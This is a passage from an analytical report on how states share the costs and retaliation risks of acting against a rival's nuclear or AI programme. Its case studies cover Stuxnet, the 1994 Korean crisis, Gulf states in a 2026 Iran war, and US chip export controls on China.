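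Voters and legislators know even less. The *Annual report 2024* (2025) of the Dutch parliament's Committee for the Intelligence and Security Services records one extra meeting about the alleged Dutch role, held with two ministers in January 2024, some 16 years after the event. The committee saw no reason to ask further questions after that. Its members are not allowed to disclose what they learn, or even what the government has failed to tell them. Wouter Scherpenisse, a researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, thinks that if the service's leaders knew about the operation, they probably contacted the responsible ministers. But he notes that the leaders may not have known, and that the agent himself may not have known he was planting a virus.

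Secrecy probably made it easier to find a few states willing to carry out a limited operation. But it made it harder to share the burden of retaliation fairly, because states that deny taking part can hardly compensate those that suffer it. A campaign lasting years would face this problem repeatedly, since each new attack would risk exposure and give the target another reason to retaliate against whoever it could reach.

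## South Korea's opposition to a strike on North Korea in 1994

South Korea opposed the air strike that the United States was considering against a North Korean reactor in 1994. It had more reason than most countries to fear a North Korean bomb, but thousands of North Korean guns were aimed at its capital, Seoul. Israel, by contrast, urged the United States more than once to attack a nuclear site that it feared.

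### From the fuel rods to the freeze

In March 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it to let IAEA inspectors check its reactor at Yongbyon. American intelligence agencies thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1994 North Korea ignored American warnings and unloaded the reactor's spent fuel in a way that hid how it had run the reactor. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* (2025) reports that this fuel could have yielded plutonium for another five or six bombs. The United States broke off talks and prepared to seek United Nations sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war.

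The Pentagon had also drawn up a plan to destroy Yongbyon with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defence, recalls in Frontline's *Ashton Carter* (2003) that the planners studied every building. They felt sure they could destroy the reactor and entomb the plutonium without a Chernobyl-style release of radioactivity.

Defence Secretary William Perry set the plan aside without rejecting it, because he thought North Korea might respond by invading the South. In Frontline's *William Perry* (2003), he says the government was "willing to risk war" over Yongbyon but not to start one. He preferred sanctions, and he wanted to send large reinforcements to South Korea first, to reduce the losses if North Korea attacked. But the reinforcements could also have helped to cause a war. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*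 argues that they would probably have led North Korea to mobilise.

On 16 June Perry was presenting the options to President Clinton when former president Jimmy Carter phoned from Pyongyang. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had told Carter that he would stop the programme at Yongbyon if the United States offered a type of reactor less useful for making weapons. Carter then announced the terms on CNN, which infuriated Clinton's officials. Clinton agreed to talks once North Korea had also promised not to refuel its old reactor.

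The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea agreed to keep Yongbyon frozen under inspection and eventually dismantle it. In return it would get two new reactors, and heavy fuel oil until they were ready.

### Who would have suffered in a war

According to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean presidential contender claims N. Korea wouldn't have nukes* (2021), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, told Clinton they expected an all-out war to kill or injure 30,000 American troops, 450,000 South Korean troops and a million civilians in and around Seoul. They estimated that it would cost $60 billion to fight and do $1 trillion of damage to South Korea's economy. Clinton wrote in his memoirs that he had received a "sobering estimate" of the losses in early May.

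Other estimates differ. The Washington Examiner reports that the Pentagon estimated up to a million casualties on both sides, and Ashton Carter remembers "many, many tens of thousands of deaths", not counting the wounded. By any of these estimates, South Koreans would have suffered far more than Americans because the fighting would have been in Korea. On the Joint Chiefs' figures, the war would have killed or injured about one in 30 South Koreans and one in 9,000 Americans.

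In the earlier inequality, a state acts if *p* · *v* + *g* > *c* + *r*. South Korea's exposure to the threat, *v*, was high, since Perry thought a North Korean bomb would weaken deterrence on the peninsula and make war there more likely. The cost of acting, *c*, was close to zero for Seoul because American forces would do the bombing. The expected retaliation, *r*, was what mattered, and we can write it as the chance of all-out war, *w*, times the loss if war came, *L*. If we leave out *g* and *c*, a state should favour the strike only if

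*w* < *p* · *v* / *L*

South Korea's *L* was 1.45 million casualties, about 48 times the American figure of 30,000. If both governments valued success equally and each counted only its own casualties, the United States would accept a chance of war about 48 times as high as South Korea would. If South Korea would accept at most a 1% chance, the United States would accept up to about 48%.

The alliance made the United States take much of the harm to South Korea into account, whereas the distant power in the earlier example ignored the harm to the frontline state. In *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), Perry said that Americans must care about South Koreans as much as about US citizens. American troops in South Korea would also have had to fight from the first day. Even so, Ashton Carter thought the strike was worth the risk, and he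 still thought so in 2003.

The strike's chance of success, *p*, was also in doubt. Ashton Carter expected the strike to set the programme back many years. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said nobody thought it would stop the programme, and that the aim was to hurt North Korea enough to bring it back to negotiations.

Cables published by the National Security Archive (2014) record that South Korea's Defence Minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry in April 1994 that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out". But Seoul did not want a soft policy either. In the spring of 1993, according to *VOA Note #7* (2008), an American diplomatic account, it was "adamantly opposed" to both war and negotiations. A companion account, *VOA Note #23* (2008), describes "considerable pressure from Seoul" as Washington turned from compromise to confrontation before the June crisis. South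 Korea wanted others to press the North hard without starting a war, and in June 1994 it was unclear whether that was possible.

### Whether Kim Young-sam stopped the strike

Kim Young-sam, South Korea's president from 1993 to 1998, later claimed that he had prevented the attack. In an interview relayed by Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 May 2000* (2000), he said that a last-minute phone call with Clinton had stopped it in June 1994. In the account carried by Fox News' *Clinton and former South Korean president argued over attacking North*, Clinton told him that he was about to bomb Yongbyon, and their calls sometimes lasted more than 40 minutes. Kim's description of the American force varied, from one aircraft carrier and seven other warships moving up the coast in that account to two carriers and 33 destroyers in Na (2009), *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994*.

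American officials reject the story. Hankyoreh reports that Gallucci and others say the two presidents did not speak by phone at that time. They did speak on 22 June, after the crisis had eased. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1994) records a friendly 15-minute call about the freeze and a planned meeting between the two Korean leaders, and does not mention a strike. Kim's own chief of staff, Park Kwan-yong, complained that Washington had planned an attack without notifying Seoul, which is hard to reconcile with a call in which Clinton announced one. Perry had also set the strike plan aside before mid-June, and Clinton was deciding on sanctions and reinforcements.

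Much of the American record remains classified, so an earlier call is possible. But Kim probably exaggerated his role, and he may have described a general objection as a single dramatic conversation.

### How an ally can veto an attack

South Korea could have influenced the decision even without such a call. The United States could have struck Yongbyon with cruise missiles or long-range bombers without South Korea's permission, but it needed South Korea for the war that might follow, because the plan for defending the peninsula was joint. Kim says he warned Clinton that South Korean troops would not take part. Whether or not he did, American planners had to consider that possibility. Ashton Carter said in 2003 that a strike would not be realistic until Washington had shown its allies that diplomacy had failed, and that it would then have the help it needed.

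The United States also needed Japan's help. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough U.S. Demand for Support* (2025) describes Japanese records from February 1994, when Washington was considering a naval blockade and a limited use of force. The United States wanted Japan to help clear mines and to open its civilian ports and airports to American forces. Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa could promise only a response "within the law", which restricted Japan's use of force. George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, asked why the United States should worry about North Korea if Japan, its neighbour, didn't. Hosokawa replied that Japan was very worried because North Korean missiles could reach it.

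Seoul had much less control over steps that might cause a war by accident. James Laney, the American ambassador, described one such step in Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Confrontation with North Korea* (2003), a record of a meeting of former officials. In mid-June the American commander in Korea phoned him, very agitated, to ask whether he had authorised a large build-up of forces that was about to begin. Laney knew nothing about it. The two men cabled Washington that nobody had arranged to evacuate civilians or considered the effect on South Korea. Laney thought the Koreans had been given little say.

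Chung Chung-wook, Kim's national security adviser, recalled that the president felt strongly about American plans to evacuate US civilians before any fighting started. The people of Seoul would have had to stay. Chung thought the evacuation alone would have done immediate and drastic damage to South Korea's economy.

An ally could similarly block an attack on an AI project if the attacker needed the ally's bases, or its army for the war that might follow. The ally would have much less say over a cyberattack, which the attacker could launch from home, although the target might still retaliate against the ally.

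### Who paid for the settlement

South Korea opposed a strike that would have put its people's lives at risk, but it agreed to pay most of the cost of the alternative, a deal to supply North Korea with two reactors. Chung put the cost of the reactors at around $5 billion. A State Department memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection estimated that South Korea would provide about $3 billion. Japan would also pay a large part. Perry recalled that the American fuel bill was $10 million or $15 million in the first year. The memorandum advised the secretary of state to praise Seoul's leadership instead of thanking it for paying the "lion's share".

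South Korea's share of the cost of the reactors was small compared with the cost of the war it might prevent. If all-out war would have cost $1 trillion, as the Joint Chiefs estimated, a strike with even a 1% chance of causing one would have cost South Korea an expected $10 billion, more than three times that share. This comparison leaves out deaths and assumes that the strike and the agreement would have worked equally well.

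Much of the agreement's benefit would have gone to other countries. In a November 1994 conversation filed with the Clinton Presidential Library's *Memcon w/ Pres Kim of South Korea 14 Jul* (1994), Clinton told Kim and the Japanese prime minister that the agreement would remove the world's biggest proliferation threat, because North Korea might sell nuclear weapons to people who would threaten other regions. Yet South Korea and Japan, the two exposed neighbours, were to pay for the reactors. This fits Olson and Zeckhauser's model better than the simpler claim that the biggest economies pay.

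### The same veto in 2017

In August 2017, as President Trump threatened North Korea over its missile and nuclear tests, South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, said that nobody could take military action on the Korean peninsula without his country's consent. Moon objected publicly, whereas Kim Young-sam's account of his objection in 1994 emerged only after that crisis.

An ally that publicly vetoes a strike reassures its own voters, but it can also weaken the threat that gets the target to negotiate. Daniel Poneman, who handled nuclear proliferation in Clinton's White House, recalled an older colleague's advice that North Korea doesn't respond to pressure, but without pressure it doesn't respond at all.

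The two allies' calculations had also diverged further. Poneman said in 2003 that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed the American view, because Washington now feared that a baseball-sized lump of North Korean plutonium could end up in an American city. This fear raised *v* for the United States, while South Korea remained just as exposed to retaliation. By 2017 North Korea also had nuclear weapons. Perry said that April that he expected with "high confidence" that a strike would bring a conventional attack on South Korea, which could grow into a nuclear war. The United States did not attack, but Moon's statement may have had little to do with that, because a strike had become much more dangerous.

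### Whether restraint was a mistake

Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Nuclear Deal with Pyongyang* quotes an unnamed American official as saying of the 1994 agreement, "Ten years from now, we'll know whether we did the right thing." By then the agreement had collapsed. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and it soon stopped supplying fuel oil. North Korea restarted Yongbyon and tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Perry later called the whole problem "perhaps the most unsuccessful exercise of diplomacy" in American history (quoted in Froscher, 2019, *North Korea's Nuclear Program*).

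Hong Joon-pyo, a South Korean presidential contender, argued in 2021 that North Korea would have no bomb if President Kim Young-sam had let Clinton attack. If so, South Korea, the most exposed state, blocked the strike that would have protected it. The argument has some force because the fuel rods that North Korea unloaded in 1994, which contained plutonium, were still at Yongbyon in 2003, when it began moving them. The opportunity did not return, because a North Korea with nuclear weapons could retaliate much more severely.

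The agreement should be compared with a strike, but its defenders compare it with doing nothing. They point to the bombs that North Korea did not build while the freeze lasted. Ashton Carter thought the country would have had several tens by 2003 without the freeze, and Gallucci thought at least 100. Brookings' *Going Critical*, a history of the crisis by Joel Wit, Poneman and Gallucci, puts the programme's potential at about thirty weapons a year.

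A successful strike might also have delayed the programme for many years, but at the risk of a war that could have killed or injured over a million people. It would probably have missed any plutonium North Korea had already separated and hidden. It also could not have stopped North Korea from enriching uranium, the route American officials expected it to take if it cheated. If Braut-Hegghammer is right about Iraq, an attack might have made North Korea more determined to get a bomb.

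South Korea was probably right to oppose a strike in 1994, when a freeze was available and went on to hold for eight years. The criticism that restraint let North Korea get the bomb applies better to the years after 2002, when the freeze had ended and neither Washington nor Seoul had replaced it with anything effective.

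## The Gulf states in the Iran war of 2026

South Korea was spared a war over Yongbyon, but the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) were hit in the Iran war. In January 2026, several of them asked the United States not to attack Iran. The United States and Israel attacked anyway in February, and Iran retaliated against all six.

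### Lobbying against an attack

In January 2026 Iran's security forces killed thousands of anti-government protesters, and President Trump threatened to attack. *Four Arab states urged against US-Iran escalation, official says* (El Dahan and Mills, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman and Egypt spent 48 hours on intense diplomacy with Washington and Tehran to prevent an attack. A senior Saudi official quoted in NDTV's *3 Gulf Nations Convinced Trump To "Give Iran A Chance"* said the three Gulf states feared "grave blowbacks in the region". On 15 January Trump signalled that he would not attack for now.

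The lobbying may have achieved less than Gulf officials suggested. The United States was only starting its largest military build-up in the region since 2003, so Trump may have had military reasons to wait. Meanwhile, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was lobbying for a joint attack aimed at Iran's leaders. Israel and the Gulf states all feared Iran and were within range of its missiles, but they gave Washington opposite advice.

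The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, while American and Iranian negotiators were still discussing the nuclear programme. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

The Gulf states had a weaker veto than South Korea had in 1994. Washington would have needed the South Korean army for the war that might follow a strike, but it did not need Gulf armies to bomb Iran. Saudi Arabia closed its airspace to the attackers, and American aircraft flew from carriers and other bases in the region.

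### What Iran's retaliation cost the Gulf

Iran began firing at Israel and at America's Arab allies within hours. It said that it was aiming at American bases and interests, and that any country that let the attackers use its territory was a legitimate target. But missiles, drones and falling debris also hit airports, hotels, homes, ports and refineries. Saudi Arabia was hit even though it had closed its airspace.

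The table shows how many missiles and drones Iran fired at each monarchy in the first weeks of the war. The figure for Oman includes only those that Oman intercepted.

| State | Missiles | Drones | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 342 | 1,699 | 18 March |
| Kuwait | 237 | 445 | 10 March |
| Saudi Arabia | at least 38 | 435 | 18 March |
| Bahrain | 132 | 234 | 18 March |
| Qatar | 203 | 87 | 18 March |
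| Oman | none counted | at least 19 | 18 March |

The Emirates drew about half of this fire. By 10 May their air defences had engaged 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones. The Turkish news agency Anadolu counted 6,413 missiles and drones fired at the six Gulf monarchies and Jordan in the first 41 days of the war.

Air defences kept the number of deaths fairly low. As of 10 May, the UAE had counted 15 dead and 245 injured, and Saudi Arabia has reported three civilians killed and 23 injured. Many of the civilians killed in the two countries came from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, whose governments had even less say in the decision to attack.

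By 29 March, the Emirates and Kuwait had fired about 75% of their Patriot interceptor missiles and Bahrain up to 87%, according to the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a research group in Washington. That left all three with much less protection against a second round of attacks.

The economic damage was probably larger than the physical damage. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas before the war (Madhani and Magdy, 2026, *Trump says Gulf leaders' input weighed heavily in decision to hold off*). The blockade raised energy prices everywhere, but the Gulf's exporters could not fully benefit because they struggled to get their oil and gas out. Saudi Arabia moved some exports through Yanbu, a port on the Red Sea, but in September the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, began an offensive that threatened shipping at the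 sea's southern exit.

Individual sites also lost a lot of production. Qatar shut its main gas complex at Ras Laffan after a drone attack. The Emirates' largest refinery, which can process 922,000 barrels of oil a day, closed after a drone started a fire. An Emirati aluminium producer said it might need a year to restore full output. Dubai's airport closed several times.

A full estimate of the war's cost would have to include lost future business. In *Gulf Leaders Didn't Want the Iran War*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the Middle East scholar Steven Cook points out that the Gulf states have bet hundreds of billions of dollars on attracting foreign workers, tourists, banks and technology firms. These people and companies will stay away if Iranian missiles can reach them. The billions that governments now spend on air defence will also reduce the money available for these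 development plans.

### From opposing the war to prolonging it

Iran apparently hoped that hurting the Gulf states would make them press Washington to end the war. Cook, writing after four weeks of war, called this a miscalculation. He found that Gulf leaders were privately frustrated with the United States and Israel for starting the war, but had advised Trump not to stop too soon rather than asking him to end it.

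Cook's explanation for the change is that an early end to the war would have left in power an Iranian government that could still hit its neighbours and might control the Strait of Hormuz. In January, the Gulf states could hope to manage that danger through diplomacy. By late March, Iran had shown that it would attack them even if they had opposed the war.

At that stage the Gulf states were already under attack but still left the fighting to others, which made them unusual free riders. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had modern warplanes, but Cook thought that joining in would bring more retaliation and that the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, would find it politically awkward to fight alongside Israel.

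Some Gulf states later attacked Iran in secret. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that the Emirates had bombed an Iranian oil refinery on Lavan Island on 8 April, and that the Saudi air force had struck missile and drone launch sites in Iran. The Emirates have not acknowledged the raid. Kuwait and Bahrain also reportedly attacked Iran, while Qatar denied a report in March that it had done so. Secrecy let these governments hit back without openly joining the American and Israeli campaign, much as it let the Netherlands help with Stuxnet. But they were retaliating against a state that was bombing them, which is different from paying to stop its nuclear programme, and the refinery and launch sites were not nuclear facilities.

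### The ceasefires and a second change of position

The fighting paused several times in 2026 without ending:

- **8 April:** A two-week ceasefire began. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, and the United States started a naval blockade of Iran.
- **21 April:** Washington announced an indefinite ceasefire, but on 7 May it bombed Iranian military sites after Iran targeted American warships.
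- **17 June:** The United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades.
- **8 July:** The ceasefire collapsed after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait.

Gulf leaders helped bring about the June agreement. The Jerusalem Post's *Gulf leaders reportedly raced to stop Trump's attack on Iran, presented deal* relays a report that Gulf and South Asian leaders hurried to prevent another American attack. According to Arab News' *Gulf, Arab states welcome US-Iran deal to end war, reopen Hormuz* (2026), Saudi Arabia and Kuwait welcomed the agreement, which provided for 60 days of detailed negotiations.

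The settlement was not a good deal for the Gulf states. Reuters' *Iran survives ‘Epic Fury,’ leaving Gulf states exposed and questioning US protection* (2026) reports that it left Iran's nuclear and missile programmes unresolved. Pinfold and Ghuloom's *Gulf states deserve a deal that delivers regional calm* (2026) complained that it failed to address the Gulf states' main security concerns. The governments that had warned against stopping the war too early thus accepted a settlement with much the same weaknesses they had feared.

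They made the same choice in August. Trump said he had shelved "the biggest attack since World War II" after hearing from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates. Madhani and Magdy report his claim that the three states told him they would "much prefer a deal as opposed to an attack" because nobody knew where an attack would lead. Trump had reason to stress their role, because it gave him an excuse to drop a threat he had made a day earlier, and he also mentioned a request from Iranian officials. But Press Trust of India's *Trump claims Gulf allies urged him to halt Iran strikes* (2026) reports that Saudi officials had voiced the same fear, and that the crown prince had warned Trump of attacks on America's regional allies.

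Fighting continued after the pause. Iran said on 2 September that it had hit American positions in Jordan, Bahrain and Iraq, and in October the Houthis fired missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia. Gulf leaders who met Trump in New York that autumn feared both more war and less American protection, according to *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026). These fears conflict, because a government that depends on the United States for its defence can object to an American war but cannot easily threaten to break with Washington over it.

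*Middle East conflict*, by Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, reports that in early December Trump ruled out another agreement with Iran, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence pact. Associated Press' *Leaders at Doha Forum voice frustration as US-Iran war and Gaza strikes* (2026) reports that the war was still dragging on as of 5 December and that Qatar's prime minister admitted his country's mediation sometimes reached a stalemate.

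### What is known of Iran's nuclear programme

After two rounds of bombing, Iran has lost much of its known capacity to enrich uranium, and outsiders know far less than before about what remains. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be working. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) adds that attackers hit nuclear facilities again in the 2026 war.

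EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's estimate of roughly 440 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60% dates from 13 June 2025, and that the agency cannot establish how much Iran has now, in what form or where.

Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, which inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when Israel began bombing. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency admitting that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was targeted in 2025.

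Murphy reports that inspectors visited only Bushehr, an undamaged power station that runs on Russian fuel, in the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026. Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since June 2025. It says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that nothing technical prevents a visit. Washington has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests that its intelligence has gaps.

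In early 2026 the IAEA had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb, and Iran would find it hard to rebuild large plants under blockade and intermittent attack. The bombing probably lengthened the time Iran would need to produce *more* highly enriched uranium. It did much less about the uranium Iran already had, and it helped to end the inspections that would have shown whether Iran was using it. An attack on an AI project could similarly make it harder to know what the target was doing if it led the target to withdraw from monitoring.

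### Why the frontline states changed their advice

The United States and Israel chose to attack, and the Gulf states bore much of the retaliation. Israel also came under fire, Iranian attacks killed American soldiers, and American voters paid more for fuel. But the earlier model of a distant power that ignores the frontline state's losses when it makes its decision describes the start of this war fairly well.

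The model also helps explain why Gulf advice changed, if we count only the retaliation a government can still avoid. The frontline state in the earlier example expected to gain 20 from an attack and lose 40 to retaliation, so it opposed the attack. Suppose the attack goes ahead anyway and the state has already lost 30 of the 40. Ending the war now would spare it at most the remaining 10, but would forfeit the gain of 20 if the attack has not yet achieved its aim. The state should therefore want the war to continue, although it still wishes the war had never begun.

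If a ceasefire has stopped the fighting and a new attack would bring fresh retaliation of 30, the state should go back to opposing an attack. This matches the order of events. The Gulf states objected in January, urged Washington on in March, and preferred a deal in June and August.

Iran's attacks also raised the value of defeating it, because they revealed how dangerous it was to its neighbours. The chance of success probably looked lower by summer, after months of war had failed to topple the government. *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026) cites Gulf sources, diplomats and analysts who judged in June that the balance of power was broadly unchanged. We can't separate these effects with so few observations, and they all point in the same direction.

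Iran's strategy of hitting its neighbours therefore looks less foolish than it did to Cook in March. It failed during the bombing, but the fear it created later gave Gulf leaders a strong reason to argue against new attacks. A state threatened with an attack on its AI project could learn that the best time to frighten frontline states is before the attack or during a pause. Actually hitting them may push them towards the attacker.

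### Whether the Gulf states had wanted an attack all along

A rival explanation is that the Gulf states always wanted someone to weaken Iran and were only afraid of being seen to help. On this view, they protested in January to protect themselves and spoke more honestly once Iran had attacked them.

Some evidence supports the view that Gulf governments secretly wanted the attack. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia had favoured a preventive attack years earlier, and the Emirati and Saudi strikes in 2026 were secret, as we would expect if those governments did not want to be seen at war with Iran. The evidence that Gulf states lobbied against the attack in January is also weaker than it looks, because it came largely from anonymous Gulf officials. A government that secretly wanted the attack would have had good reason to tell journalists that it had tried to prevent it, since Tehran would read the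 reports.

The explanation fits the summer less well. By then Iran had treated the Gulf states as enemies, so they had less to lose by being seen to support the war. Yet in August they reportedly argued against the largest attack yet, which they would have had reason to support if they had simply wanted Iran weakened. Cook's account of their private frustration also suggests that their objections were more than a public performance.

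The two explanations can both be true, because a state can want its rival weakened and still sincerely oppose an attack that would harm its own interests too much. The January advice then depends on how much harm the state expects, as the model implies. What Gulf leaders told Trump privately in the weeks before 28 February would be better evidence, but governments often keep such conversations secret for decades, as they did with those from the 1994 Korean crisis.

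The six monarchies also differed among themselves, so an average "Gulf position" hides some of the variation. The Emirates, which suffered the most attacks, bombed Iran. Qatar mediated, and Oman discussed shipping through the strait with Tehran.

### A war about more than nuclear weapons

The war is an imperfect test of which states would accept losses to stop a weapons programme, because the United States had other reasons for attacking. These included overthrowing Iran's government, responding to the killing of protesters and taking Iranian oil and gas. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, reopening it became another aim. In January, Gulf states lobbied against an attack that the United States had threatened in response to the killings, so their opposition does not show how they would have viewed a strike on nuclear sites alone.

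The wider aims probably also made the retaliation worse, because leaders have much less reason to hold back when their enemies are trying to kill them than when they expect to survive. In June 2025, when American bombers hit only nuclear sites, Iran warned before firing at the American base in Qatar and nobody died. In 2026, after the attackers killed Iran's supreme leader and called on Iranians to overthrow the government, Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at its neighbours. Iran had other reasons to respond more harshly the second time, including that its earlier restraint had not prevented another attack.

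A state planning to attack a rival's AI project could therefore reduce the danger to its own allies by striking the project but not the government. That would work only if the rival's leaders believed the attack was limited to the project, and they might not if they saw the project as essential to their survival.

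## American chip export controls on China since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has limited the AI chips that China can buy. These export controls are the closest real case of a state paying to slow a rival's AI development. They are a form of trade denial and have led to lost money and trade, but no deaths.

### What the rules denied to China

The first rules came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for:

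- advanced AI chips, and computers that contain them
- parts for Chinese supercomputers
- certain equipment for making advanced chips in China
- work by American people and companies that helps to make such chips there

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would refuse most chip export licences by default. Its stated reasons were China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. These concerns are narrower than a fear that China would seek decisive power.

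The United States imposed its chip control without waiting for its allies. BIS called the control "unilateral" and promised to replace it if an international export-control group adopted a common one. The United States could act alone because American firms design the leading AI chips, and the foreign factories that make most of them, chiefly TSMC's in Taiwan, rely on American software and machines. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, the United States claims control over some goods that foreign firms make with such technology. A Taiwanese factory that made a banned chip for a Chinese customer would break American law and could lose access to the tools it needs.

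Trade denial is usually only as strong as its weakest participant, just as the dike in Hirshleifer's example protects an island only as well as its lowest section. For AI chips, however, the United States controlled technology that almost every supplier needed. It had less control over chipmaking equipment, because Dutch and Japanese firms make some of the most important machines.

### Tightening and easing since 2023

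The controls have since moved in both directions:

- **October 2023:** Two new rules, which Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) summarises, tightened the limits on chips and equipment. They caught chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, had adapted to escape the 2022 rule by slowing the connections between them.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and models that President Biden's administration had issued in January. Companies would have had to comply two days later.
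- **April to August 2025:** Washington required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy the 2023 rules. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.
- **September to November 2025:** BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change for a year during a trade truce with China.
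- **January 2026:** BIS opened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.
- **November 2026:** BIS extended the controls to Chinese firms that rent restricted chips in other countries.

The January 2026 change was the largest relaxation. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS judges each application for chips of roughly the H200's class on its merits. It scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The new ceiling is 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold of 4,800. The seller must show that the sale won't delay chips for American customers and that the buyer screens its users. An American laboratory must test the chips, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.

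The US government also takes a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and that the United States charges a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country on their way to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government collected about $600 million. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments without explanation.

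The latest rule closes a gap in the earlier ones, which restricted the delivery of chips more tightly than their remote use. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. Under the January rule, oddly, a Chinese company could apply for H200s to use in Shenzhen with some hope of success, but BIS would presumptively deny a licence to send them to the same company in Malaysia.

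### Who paid

The table combines losses that firms have reported with forecasts and estimates, so its figures should not be added up. The figures for American chip and equipment makers come from the companies' statements to investors. The cloud figure is an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The ASML figure is a JPMorgan estimate, reported in Pascoe's *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (2026).

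| Who | What it lost or could lose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Stock and orders for the H20 after April 2025 | $4.5 billion charge |
| Nvidia | H20 sales it could not deliver that quarter | $2.5 billion |
| AMD | Stock of its own chip for China, 2025 | About $800 million charge |
| Applied Materials and Lam Research | Sales of chipmaking equipment in 2023 | Each forecast a loss of up to $2.5 billion |
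| Cloud and server firms | Business delayed or cancelled since the November 2026 rule | $12.58 billion |
| ASML | Sales it would lose under a pending American bill | About 10% of revenue |
| Dutch and Japanese governments | Friction with China and with their own exporters | No reliable figure |
| Ford and Suzuki | Magnets made with Chinese rare earths, 2025 | Temporary halts in car production |

Nvidia's loss on the H20 was large because few other customers wanted a deliberately weakened chip. When Nvidia can't make enough of its ordinary chips to meet demand, it can sell those refused to China to other buyers and lose little. China provided about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the controls. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed sales to China were about 2% of the $115.8 billion total given in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).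 The AI boom has made the controls much easier for American firms to bear, so they are little evidence of whether the United States would accept a painful cost.

ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for machines that print circuits onto chips, has also prospered. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that its third-quarter sales reached a record €11.7 billion and that China is expected to provide around 20% of the year's total. Relative to its size, ASML therefore has far more Chinese business to lose than Nvidia.

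### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

In October 2022 American equipment makers lost Chinese customers whom their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still serve. President Biden met both countries' leaders in January 2023, and by the end of the month their governments had agreed to impose their own controls. Without naming China in their rules, Japan restricted 23 kinds of equipment from July and the Netherlands restricted some of ASML's more advanced machines from September.

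The Dutch and Japanese governments had their own worries about China's armed forces, but they also knew that Washington could act without them. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over exports of some older ASML machines because they contain American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models a year later. In December 2024 Washington exempted both countries from new American rules on foreign-made equipment. An ally could thus restrict its own exports to keep control of licensing that Washington would probably take over otherwise.

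The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would make that threat explicit. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) explains that the American government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable controls on chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their firms. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress was due to take up in December 2026.

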